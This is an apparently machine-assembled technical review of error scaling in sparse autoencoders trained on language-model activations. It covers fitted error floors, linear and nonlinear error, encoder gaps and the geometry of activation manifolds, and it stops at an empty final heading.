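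Longer training may not help if it only repeats the same data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats the number of distinct activations and the total number of training presentations as separate variables. It applies the finding from language-model research that repeated data bring diminishing returns, and models how activation diversity and dictionary width interact. A wide dictionary especially needs fresh data because each latent is active on so few tokens. With 60 latents active per token, an average latent in Gemma Scope is active on about 15 million training tokens at the narrowest of the seven widths, but on only 0.9 million at the widest.

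Dead latents can bend the curve in the same way. A pure power law fitted to the first two of the three errors would match the third if only 45% of the widest dictionary's latents ever activated.

Differences in sparsity are another possible cause of the bend, because the seven dictionaries each have only about 60 active latents. By the GPT-4 law, a dictionary of 131,072 latents with 66 active instead of 60 would have an error about 1.5% lower, which is large compared with a bend of 4%.

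### Fitting every layer of two models

The GPT-4 law describes a single layer. To learn how scaling differs between layers, Zaher and colleagues measured all 844 Gemma Scope checkpoints for the residual streams of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The checkpoints cover 68 layers, but most layers have dictionaries of only two widths. Two widths give only two errors at a given sparsity, which is too few to determine the three unknowns in a law with a floor, so they fitted a law without a floor at every layer. They could add a floor at only six layers, three in each model, which had dictionaries of at least three widths.

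At these six layers they used the same six-coefficient form as Gao and colleagues. They ran the search from eight starting points, including Gao and colleagues' own coefficients, and kept the best result. The released dictionaries have irregular sparsities, so Zaher and colleagues first interpolated the errors to nine common values of *k* between 16 and 192. They then removed three kinds of data:

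- widths at which the error rises instead of falling
- widths at which the exponent is implausible or increases with width
- values of *k* at which the exponent breaks the trend across sparsities.

Of 212 combinations of layer, width and sparsity, 193 remained. Most of the other 19 were at the two largest widths, which were also the furthest from convergence.

Zaher and colleagues justify these filters by the form of the law, which allows neither rising errors nor erratic exponents. Data filtered this way are weaker evidence for that form. If the true curve were a pure power law with random measurement errors, the slope would steepen between widths about as often as it flattened. Removing only the cases that steepen would leave a bend, and the fitted curve would have a floor that the true curve lacks. Removing widths with rising errors has the opposite effect, because it discards some undertrained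 dictionaries that flatten the curve. Each of these two filters removed about ten points, so the net effect could be small, but refitting without them would be a useful check.

They also compared the law with three alternatives: a sum of two power laws, a curve with a gradual transition between two levels, and a law with a more complicated dependence on *k*. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores how well a curve fits, with a penalty for each coefficient. The power law plus a constant scored best at five of the six layers and was competitive at the sixth.

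This is good evidence that fitting the data does not require a more complicated curve, but weak evidence that the error stops falling. A power law plus a constant is a sum of two power laws in which the second exponent is exactly zero. If the true second exponent were 0.04, the two curves would fit almost equally well over the available widths, and the one with fewer coefficients would have the better AIC. The usual AIC calculation also treats data points as independent, but errors at neighbouring sparsities are interpolated between the same checkpoints.

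### How a floor changes the exponent

The decision to include a floor also affects the estimated rate of improvement. Zaher and colleagues derive the size of the effect. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the reducible errors at a narrow width *n*₁ and a wide one *n*₂. If the true curve has exponent α and floor *B*, a fit without a floor finds a lower exponent:

α − ln[(1 + *B*/*R*₂) ÷ (1 + *B*/*R*₁)] ÷ ln(*n*₂/*n*₁)

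On Engels and colleagues' curve, the reducible error falls from 0.125 at the narrowest width to 0.033 at the widest. The formula turns the exponent of 0.317 into 0.084, the exponent of the pure power law through the two ends. Someone who leaves out a real floor would therefore greatly underestimate how much widening helps at first, and would expect it to keep helping forever.

The effect is large in Zaher and colleagues' results. When the curves are fitted without a floor, the exponents at the three layers of the smaller model range from 0.23 down to 0.12, which would suggest that some layers improve almost twice as fast as others. With a floor, all three exponents are between 0.38 and 0.40, and the layers differ mainly in where they level off. Zaher and colleagues relate these differences to the geometry of the activations.

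Conversely, if the curve flattens because the dictionaries are undertrained, a fit with a floor attributes the flattening to the floor and makes the exponent too steep. A comparison with GPT-4 gives some reason to suspect this. Zaher and colleagues note that, with 50 active latents, their exponents from fits without a floor are within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181 at a similar relative depth. But GPT-4's exponent comes from a fit with a floor, and the corresponding Gemma exponents are between 0.38 and 0.40, about twice as steep. Differences between models, layers and SAE types could also explain this gap.

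Zaher and colleagues say that their results apply to the dictionaries as released, which were trained unequally. They leave open whether the error would persist at infinite width. They say that answering this would require dictionaries of more widths at every layer.

### A floor from three widths

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a floor with even less to go on. They were looking for dictionaries that still work after a user discards the less important latents, and their scaling law has extra terms for the number of latents kept. Its constant has the same form as in the GPT-4 law:

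exp(−2.13 − 0.13 ln *k*)

With 64 active latents this is 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-4. Part of the difference could be real, because the dictionaries describe layer 2 of the smaller Gemma 2 model, and Zaher and colleagues found that errors rise through the early layers and peak near the middle.

However, the three widths run only from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a factor of four. Over a range this narrow, Engels and colleagues' curve would differ from a pure power law by only about 0.5% at the middle width, instead of 4%. Training also used only 50 million tokens, compared with 4 billion or more for Gemma Scope.

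Peter and Søgaard report that their law explains 97.8% of the variance in the logarithm of the error, but that is weak evidence about the constant. A pure power law explains 98% of the variance in log error across the seven points on Engels and colleagues' curve, even though that curve has a floor of 0.186 and the power law has none. Most of the variance comes from the overall fall in error, which almost any decreasing curve can match.

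### What happened with language models

Researchers who study language models have good reason to expect a constant term in their scaling curves, and they have more data to fit than researchers who study feature dictionaries. Their best-known estimate of that constant still needed correcting.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law for the loss of a language model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, as part of the work that produced the model Chinchilla:

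loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimated it at 1.69 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the same equation to data reconstructed from a published plot and obtained 1.82. At these losses, a model would on average be as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 5.4 or 6.2 equally likely options, respectively.

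The stated precision was much further off. The ratio *a* = β ÷ (α + β) determines how quickly a model should grow as the training budget increases. Hoffmann and colleagues gave it a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider, and pointed out that the original precision would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs.

The cause was a small mistake in the fitting code. The optimiser worked with the average of the errors over training runs instead of their sum, which made it stop too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated uncertainty by refitting the law to resampled data. Because the optimiser stopped early in each refit, the coefficients barely moved from their starting values, and the estimates agreed closely with one another.

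*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms the correction using the original figure. Its method recovered 115 data points from the figure file and refitted the law, giving an interval about 0.045 wide instead of 0.001. The central estimate stayed near 0.50, which still supports the main practical conclusion that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

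That conclusion depends on the exponents, which describe how the loss changes within the range of the data. A floor estimate is less secure because it extrapolates to widths far outside that range. It also relies on fewer observations, with at most seven widths per layer in Gemma Scope. Yet Gao and colleagues, Engels and colleagues, and Peter and Søgaard all give their constants without confidence intervals.

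### What a credible fit needs

A wider range of dictionary widths would help most, because the bend grows roughly with the square of the range's logarithm. If Engels and colleagues' curve is right, it differs from a pure power law at the middle width by 0.5% over a fourfold range, 4% over a 64-fold range and nearly 10% over a 1,024-fold range. Several widths in between are needed to tell a steady bend from one bad dictionary.

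All the dictionaries must also be equally close to convergence. Zaher and colleagues did this on synthetic data by training dictionaries of five widths under one stopping rule. They stopped training each dictionary when its error on new data had improved by less than 1% over four consecutive checks or had become negligible, or after 20,000 steps. For real activations, the tolerance would have to be small compared with the bend, which would take a lot of training. Extending the Gemma Scope series to 16.8 million latents would take about 360 billion tokens by the *n*^0.65 rule, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their dictionary of that size on 40 billion.

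The widest dictionaries are more useful as a test than as part of the fit. Researchers could fit several curves to dictionaries of up to a million latents, publish the predictions and then train a wider one. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a fully trained dictionary of 16.8 million latents with 60 active should have an FVU of 0.200 if the fitted constant of 0.186 is a real floor, and 0.174 if the error follows a single power law. A result near 0.174 would rule out that floor for this method, while one near 0.200 would rule out the single power law but not the sum of two power laws, which predicts 0.192.

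Confidence intervals should reflect differences between training runs. Resampling the evaluation tokens is not enough, because the dictionaries stay the same and a badly trained one will have a high error on every sample. Training several dictionaries at each width from different random starts would capture some of this variation. It would not reveal undertraining that affects every dictionary of a given width, so convergence needs a separate check.

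The interval for the floor should also cover the estimates from every form of curve that fits about equally well. For Engels and colleagues' data, it would then run from zero to at least 0.186 at infinite width. The curve with a constant term and the sum of two power laws would be easier to tell apart at a billion latents, where they predict a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.190 and 0.162 respectively, but full training at that width would take over 5 trillion tokens. The choice of curve matters much less when predicting the FVU of moderately larger dictionaries. All four curves in the comparison predict an FVU between 0.17 and 0.20 at 16.8 million latents, so a 16-fold increase in width would remove at most about a fifth of the error that remains at a million latents.

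## Splitting the remaining error into predictable and unpredictable parts

A scaling curve reduces each dictionary's error to one number, but the error on a single activation is a vector whose direction and length may show what kind of thing the dictionary is missing. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map can predict much of this vector from the activation, and that at some layers the unpredictable part hardly shrank as dictionaries grew. This made the unpredictable part a candidate for the floor.

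### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily, and kept about 247,000 activations. They tested 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope, a similar public collection for Llama. The procedure for each SAE was:

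1. Compute the error vector, **x** − **x̂**, for every activation.
2. On 150,000 activations, find the matrix *M* for which *M***x**, plus an offset, comes closest to the error vector.
3. Call this prediction the linear error and the rest of the error vector the nonlinear error.
4. On the other 97,000 activations, measure *R*², the share of the error's variance that the map predicts.
5. Fit a second regression that predicts only the squared length of the error vector.

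The nonlinear error also has its own version of FVU:

nonlinear FVU = average of ‖**x** − **x̂** − *M***x**‖² ÷ average of ‖**x** − **x̄**‖²

The linear and nonlinear errors are uncorrelated, so their contributions add up to the SAE's total FVU.

The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error vector, depending on the SAE. Wider SAEs and those with more active latents had less predictable errors. These percentages are averages over coordinates, which Shi and colleagues warn can differ from the share of total variance that the map predicts. For example, if one coordinate of the error has a variance of 9 and an *R*² of 90%, and another has a variance of 1 and an *R*² of 10%, the average is 50%, but the map predicts 82% of the total variance.

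Shrinkage alone does not explain the result. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, and an SAE that makes every reconstruction too short leaves an error in line with the activation. But the error vectors predicted by the map had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations.

The second regression did even better, predicting between 70% and 95% of the variance in squared length. Engels and colleagues take this as a sign that the error contains missing features. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features, one with strength 3 when present and another with strength 2. They add 9 and 4 to the squared length. They add the same amounts to the dot product of the error with a vector made of 3 times the first direction plus 2 times the second, so a linear probe can predict the squared length exactly. The prediction is less exact when strengths vary or directions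 overlap. Simpler predictors, such as token identity or activation length, did much worse except in the first few layers.

Larger SAEs also mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well. This would happen if each token had its own floor, but it would also happen without any floor if widening the dictionary reduced every token's error by the same percentage.

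### Nonlinear error as a candidate floor

At two middle layers, layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger one, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed sparsity. At layer 20, with about 60 active latents, it stayed near 0.122 while the linear error fell. The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. The total FVU cannot be lower than its nonlinear part, so if the nonlinear FVU stayed at 0.122 for all widths, no SAE in this family could have a total FVU below 0.122.

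Engels and colleagues divided the error into three parts using this constant and their fitted scaling curve, which levels off at 0.186. The table lists values calculated from their fits.

| Part of the error | 16,384 latents | 1.05 million latents | Unlimited width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features, which wider SAEs would learn | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Linear error that remains | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
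| Nonlinear error | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total FVU | 0.311 | 0.219 | 0.186 |

The last column depends on two extrapolations, the fitted asymptote and the assumption that the nonlinear error stays constant beyond a million latents. Engels and colleagues present the second as a hypothesis based on the widths they could test. At the four other layers they examined in detail, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as width grew, although those layers have too few SAEs to show the trend clearly. It also fell at the middle layers when more latents were active, so any floor would apply only at a given sparsity. If the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries are undertrained, more training might also lower their nonlinear error.

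### How the two parts differ

If nonlinear error is a limit and linear error is mostly missing features, the two should behave differently. Engels and colleagues first repeated the squared-length regression on each part. The length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict, which suggests that it contains fewer missing features. But some of this difference may result from how the linear error is defined, because it is a linear function of the activation, and a linear probe predicts the activation's squared length almost perfectly.

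They then took one SAE from layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, with 16,384 latents and about 60 active, and trained a new SAE on each part of its error. The SAE trained on linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on nonlinear error about 0.59. To compare interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from example texts, then use the explanation to predict whether the latent would be active on other texts. Across 1,000 latents from each SAE, scores were about 5 percentage points higher for linear error than for nonlinear error.

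These differences are in the expected direction but small. A sparse dictionary explained about 41% of the supposedly irreducible part of the error, compared with 46% of the other part. If the new SAEs had the same width and sparsity as the original, both figures exceed the limit for structureless noise. By Fletcher and colleagues' counting bound, a dictionary of that size can explain at most 27% of the variance (an FVU of 73%) in noise spread evenly over the 3,584 dimensions of this model's residual stream. The result doesn't show that the original SAE could have captured the same structure, because the second SAE uses extra active latents. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the nonlinear error contains nothing a sparse dictionary can represent.

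### What a failed linear prediction can show

Nonlinear error depends on the SAE as much as on the activations. A linear map can predict the activation **x** from itself perfectly, so any part of the error **x** − **x̂** that it fails to predict must come from the SAE's reconstruction, **x̂**. Apart from its sign, the nonlinear error is the part of **x̂** that is not a linear function of **x**.

A perfect SAE has a nonlinear FVU of zero, but so does a useless one that always outputs the mean activation. The useless SAE's error is the activation minus the mean, which a linear map of the activation predicts exactly. As a dictionary improves from useless to perfect, its nonlinear FVU can therefore rise and then fall, and it may look flat in between.

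Nonlinear error can also include features that the dictionary could easily learn. In the example of two rare features that share one dimension as +1 and −1, an SAE with a latent for only the first makes an error whenever the second appears alone. A linear map predicts only half the variance of this error. The other half counts as nonlinear error, even though one more latent pointing in the negative direction would remove all of it.

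The same thing happens with many features in many dimensions. Suppose an SAE reproduces its learned features perfectly, and the missing features carry a share *f* of the variance. Suppose also that the two groups are independent and both spread evenly over all directions. The best linear guess at the missing part is then *f* times the activation. This gives a linear error of *f*² and a nonlinear error of *f*(1 − *f*), as fractions of the total variance.

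| Share of variance in missing features | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 31.1% | 9.7% | 21.4% |
| 21.9% | 4.8% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rows for 31.1% and 21.9% use the total errors that Engels and colleagues' curve gives for 16,384 and 1.05 million latents. The nonlinear error falls by only a fifth between these two rows, although in this model all of it disappears once the dictionary is complete.

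Real activations do not follow this model closely. At layer 20, the nonlinear error is lower than the model predicts and changes less with width. Subtracting 0.122 from the total implies that a linear map predicts about 61% of the error at the narrowest width and 44% at the widest, roughly twice the model's share. This supports Engels and colleagues' view that SAEs miss whole regions of activation space.

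Their own tests on artificial data show that the results depend heavily on how the features are arranged. In one test they used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations, so they knew every feature, and then hid some latents and added noise. The nonlinear error stayed flat as they hid more latents, and it had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise they had added to the reconstruction. In another test they built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. Even without noise, the unexplained variance rose and then fell as they removed features, roughly following the parabola *f*(1 − *f*).

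Engels and colleagues suspect that random vectors don't represent real features well. They cite *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), which found that GPT-2 responds differently to real activations than to random combinations of latents. This is a fair objection to the second test, but the first test assumes that the missing features are arranged like those an SAE has already found, and nobody knows whether they are.

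Linearly predictable error also does not necessarily come from features that a wider SAE would learn. If the dictionary leaves out a few dimensions filled with noise, a linear map can predict the error perfectly, but a sparse dictionary may still need enormous width to capture it. Even a learnable feature can stay in the residual. Dorrell shows that a dictionary can satisfy the conditions for an optimum while leaving a feature out, provided the feature varies widely enough while the dictionary's latents are inactive. But if a missing feature occurs only together with a learned one, as "labrador" does with "dog", the optimal dictionary must mix it into the learned latent.

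A later use of the same method shows that the split depends strongly on the SAE. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for layer 20 of the two Gemma models on about 50 million tokens of medical text. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope ones. For the larger model, the one they analysed, the medical SAEs' errors were less linearly predictable, but their nonlinear FVU was higher. They conclude that the medical SAEs had learned most of the relevant linear features and left a smaller, harder remainder. The nonlinear FVU could also be higher because an SAE that reconstructs more of the activation has more output that can be nonlinear. With either explanation, a better dictionary for the same layer had more of the error that was supposed to be constant, so 0.122 cannot be a fixed property of that layer.

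### Encoder error

Engels and colleagues suggest that nonlinear error comes mostly from mistakes the SAE makes on features it has already learned, which they call "introduced error". If so, a better encoder might remove much of it without any change to the dictionary.

The amortisation gap is the loss from using an SAE's fast one-step encoder instead of solving a separate optimisation problem for each activation. O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an ordinary SAE encoder always has this gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together, even if the activation contains enough information to recover all the features.

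Three colours in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, show why. If colours 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation has length 1 and its dot product with each of their directions is 0.5. An encoder that uses these dot products gives both colours half their strength and leaves 25% of the activation's squared length unexplained. Different weights cannot fix this. The encoder's score for colour 1 would have to be 1 when colour 1 appears alone, with colour 2 or with colour 3. Those three activations do not lie on one line, so the only linear function with an offset that equals 1 at all three is the constant 1, which would give colour 1 a score of 1 on every input.

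The theorem shows that the gap is above zero but doesn't give its size. *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a 2026 paper on sparse inference, describes the gap as largest when features are correlated or form hierarchies, which is probably the case in language models.

To measure the gap at layer 20, Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit. This algorithm repeatedly adds the latent that best matches the current residual and adjusts the strengths of the latents chosen so far, until it has used as many latents as the original encoder did. The total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. They think the algorithm may correct easy errors, such as shrinkage, that a linear map could predict. Since gradient pursuit never replaces a latent it has chosen, it can miss the best code, so the true encoder error could be larger.

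O'Neill and Klindt found a larger improvement on GPT-2 small. They trained one SAE with an ordinary encoder and another whose encoder had an extra hidden layer, each with 16,896 latents and about 40 active. The extra layer reduced the FVU by 18%, from 0.062 to 0.051, and the latents were about equally interpretable. But the two SAEs learned separate dictionaries, so some of the gain may come from a better dictionary rather than better codes. Both SAEs also used the strength penalty that causes shrinkage.

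*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) more directly compares the encoder with a pursuit algorithm, which selects latents step by step, in SAEs with restricted connections between latents and activation coordinates. In the most restricted version, the latents chosen by the two methods overlapped by about 82%. Recomputing the strengths of the latents chosen by pursuit lowered the relative error by 0.024. For an ordinary SAE, pursuit was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder, which explains why researchers rarely use it on large datasets.

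Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error from information outside the SAE. Because the residual stream is a running sum, they fit a linear regression on the reconstructions from SAEs at earlier parts of the network. This reduced the nonlinear error more than gradient pursuit had.

| Method | Reduction in total error | Reduction in nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient pursuit with the same dictionary (Gemma 2 9B) | 3–5% | Almost none |
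| Prediction from earlier SAEs (Gemma 2 9B) | 6–10% | 4–14% |
| Encoder with a hidden layer, retrained dictionary (GPT-2 small) | 18% | Not measured |

The layer-20 SAE's reconstruction predicted 50% of its nonlinear error, far more than the earlier SAEs did. Engels and colleagues caution that this is partly automatic, because the reconstruction is one of the terms in the nonlinear error.

None of these methods comes close to removing the error, but they cover only a few of the possible changes to an SAE. Gradient pursuit, for example, uses a fixed dictionary that was trained with a different encoder. A dictionary trained together with a stronger encoder could do better. But lower error would not guarantee a better explanation. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark on which encoders based on matching pursuit, a similar step-by-step method, reconstructed activations well but recovered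 the true features poorly. These encoders reduced the error by exploiting overlaps between features.

### How much the errors hurt the model

The unexplained part matters because it can affect the network's output more than random noise would. Early in 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors "pathological" because they seemed to fall in directions to which the model was unusually sensitive.

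The comparison depends on what counts as a random direction. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, whereas Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point anywhere. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that such perturbations have unusually weak effects. They instead generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and moved the original activation towards them.

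This baseline was also flawed, because moving from one activation towards another subtracts part of the original, which is damaging in itself. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by taking the difference between two other activations, real or generated, scaling it to the length of the SAE error, and adding it to the original. They tested this on about 2 million tokens.

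Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result for evenly spread noise, but with the new baselines, random errors generally did about as much damage as SAE errors. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs of different sparsities, but the match varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why. In a note added later to the earlier post with Mendel, Heimersheim wrote that the flawed baseline might largely explain one of the post's main findings, that the model is especially sensitive to the directions of other real activations.

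SAE errors look less unusual in the corrected comparison, but they still affect the model. On average, they disturb it about as much as a realistic change of the same size, and more than evenly spread noise would. The nonlinear part of the error also matters. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the lost predictive accuracy returned. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps restored slightly more than expected. The network therefore appears to use the information in the nonlinear error about as much as the rest of what the SAE leaves out.

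## Dense, curved and rare structure as causes of a floor

Error falls slowly as a dictionary widens, and researchers have proposed three kinds of structure in activations that could explain why. Part of each activation may vary in many directions at once, features may lie on curved surfaces instead of straight lines, or most features may be too rare for a dictionary of feasible width to include. None of these would leave any error at unlimited width, so none can produce a floor for dictionaries in general. But each can make the error curve look level at feasible widths, and they differ in what, besides more width, would lower the error.

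### Dense and noise-like components

Under Gao and colleagues' "spectrum of structure" hypothesis, the flat part of the scaling curve comes from noise-like components, on which SAEs improve very slowly. These components are dense, meaning they contribute to nearly every activation, and each spreads over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a simple model of this situation, in which each activation has a fixed strength along one stable direction, plus Gaussian variation spread evenly over many perpendicular directions.

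Suppose the stable part has strength 1 and the variation has an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, so its typical strength along each is 0.1. An encoder that ignores strengths below 0.3 keeps the stable direction but loses 97% of the variation, even if the dictionary has latents pointing both ways along all 100 directions. If all the variation lay along a single direction, the same threshold would lose less than 1% of it. In the 100-direction case, an encoder that instead kept the ten largest strengths would recover about 41% of the variation. Allowing more active latents would recover the rest. A wider dictionary would help only by adding latents that point along combinations of the 100 directions, and there are far too many combinations to cover.

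Some dense latents reflect real structure in the activations rather than noise. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these latents are an artifact of training, they took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. Training for longer also did not reduce the number of dense latents.

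Many dense latents have identifiable functions. Some track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or context, others promote words that start with a particular letter, and a few affect how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a signal that varies in both directions along a line.

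An SAE can easily capture a dense signal of this kind with two latents, only one of which is active at a time. The main drawback is that the signal uses up one of the active latents on most tokens. By the GPT-4 scaling law, an SAE with a million latents has an error about 3% higher with 50 active latents than with 60, so ten such signals would increase the error slightly. They become a serious obstacle only when they outnumber the active latents. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with 512 active latents learned many dense latents, and that their error depended much less on width.

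Some of the apparently unstructured remainder may also be predictable from earlier text. An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, so information that persists across a passage takes up active latents on every token. *Priors in Time* (2025) instead splits an activation into a part that can be predicted from the preceding context and a part that is new. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the idea on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B by adding a contribution from the latents that were active on an earlier token. This improved reconstruction, and when that token was the immediately preceding one, the added contributions mostly pointed in the same directions as before. Noise that is independent from token to token could not produce this improvement, so at least part of the error has structure that a decoder with memory could use without being wider.

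### Features on curved surfaces

Some concepts seem to need more than the single direction that the linear representation hypothesis gives each feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sets of prompts that differed only in a date, colour or temperature, and examined the activations at layer 19. Times across the days of the week formed a circle, years formed a helix and colours formed a curved bowl. Moving an activation along these shapes, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses them.

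Shapes like these are manifolds, which are smooth curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional equivalents. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it takes a two-dimensional plane to contain it.

An SAE can represent a circle with a small fixed group of latents that spans the plane, or it can tile the circle with many latents that each cover a short arc. A penalty on total strength favours tiling because, as in Dorrell's analysis, the penalty is lowest when a latent points exactly along the activation. To rebuild a point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1, two latents along the axes need a total strength of 1.41, while an extra latent at that angle needs 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a more general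 version of this result. The extra latent lowers the penalty without lowering the error, so an SAE can devote more latents to a manifold without improving FVU.

Bhalla and colleagues found an intermediate case in Llama, where the dictionary preserved the geometry of manifolds but spread it across many partly redundant latents. For each manifold, they picked the latents that explained the most variance and measured how much these explained together as more were added. The total levelled off only well beyond the number of latents needed to span the manifold's subspace. On the years helix, for instance, some latents responded to the last digit of the year and others to the decade.

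### Tangents and second-order error

Near any one point, a smooth curve is close to its tangent, the straight line that touches it there. For manifolds of higher dimension, the equivalent is a tangent plane. The approximation gets worse with distance. On a circle of radius 1, a point at an angle θ from where the tangent touches the circle is 1 − cos θ away from the tangent line. For small angles in radians, this is about θ²/2. This is a second-order error, meaning that it grows with the square of the distance.

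The table shows how well evenly spaced tangent lines approximate the whole circle when each point uses the nearest one.

| Tangent lines | Largest angle from a touching point | Largest distance from the line | Average squared error (share of variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60° | 0.50 | 5.3% |
| 6 | 30° | 0.13 | 0.36% |
| 12 | 15° | 0.034 | 0.023% |
| 24 | 7.5° | 0.009 | 0.0015% |

Once the angles are small, each doubling of the number of lines cuts the distance to about a quarter and the squared error to about a sixteenth.

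An SAE with two active latents can span the plane of a circle, so it would not need tangent lines to approximate it. A manifold with *d* intrinsic dimensions can bend into as many as *d*(*d* + 1)/2 further directions, so covering both the tangent plane and the bending around a point with a fixed set of latents takes up to *d* + *d*(*d* + 1)/2 of them. That is 2 for a circle but 230 for a manifold with 20 intrinsic dimensions. Zaher and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26 at the six Gemma layers where they could fit floors, which would require 135 to 377 active latents. With only 50, the SAE has to switch between sets of latents as the activation moves along the manifold.

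### Does curvature predict the scaling curve?

To test whether such geometry affects scaling, Zaher and colleagues measured it at every layer of the two Gemma 2 models. They estimated intrinsic dimension by comparing each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. To estimate curvature, they fitted one local plane to an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then calculated how much larger the share of variance outside the plane was in the wider neighbourhood. They measured the geometry and the SAE errors on separate text.

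Layers with more curvature had smaller width exponents, so widening the dictionary helped less there. In the 9-billion-parameter model, a regression on curvature alone predicted the exponent of each held-out layer with an *R*² of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for intrinsic dimension alone. In the smaller model, the figures were 0.98 and 0.82.

Leaving out one layer is an easy test, because neighbouring layers are very similar. Zaher and colleagues therefore also left out blocks of consecutive layers, along with the layer on each side. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together still predicted the exponents well, with an *R*² of 0.96 for the larger model and 0.83 for the smaller one. The best formula based only on a layer's depth had an *R*² of 0.18 for the larger model and did worse than guessing the mean for the smaller one.

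This is strong evidence that the geometric measures are related to SAE scaling, but it doesn't show that curvature is the cause. The exponents come from fits without a floor, so a low exponent may mean only that the curve flattens within the tested widths. Undertraining would also flatten it, and layers that are hard to reconstruct may be further from convergence. The curvature measure is ambiguous too. If activations are sums of many straight features, a wider neighbourhood includes activations that differ in more features, so more of the variance could fall outside the local plane even without curvature.

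The synthetic experiment avoids most of these problems. Zaher and colleagues generated 150 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space by taking flat sheets with 4 to 16 dimensions and bending all but 13 of them with random waves. They chose the amount of bending independently of the dimension. They then trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and between 256 and 4,096 latents in total. The SAEs rebuilt the flat sheets almost perfectly, with errors below 0.002%. For the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the results were:

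| Quantity | *R*² from intrinsic dimension | *R*² from curvature | *R*² from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The six floors fitted to real Gemma layers are consistent with this, since within each model the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension also had higher floors. But the fits cover only three layers per model, and if every order were equally likely, both models would match by chance one time in 36.

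### Does the curvature error survive infinite width?

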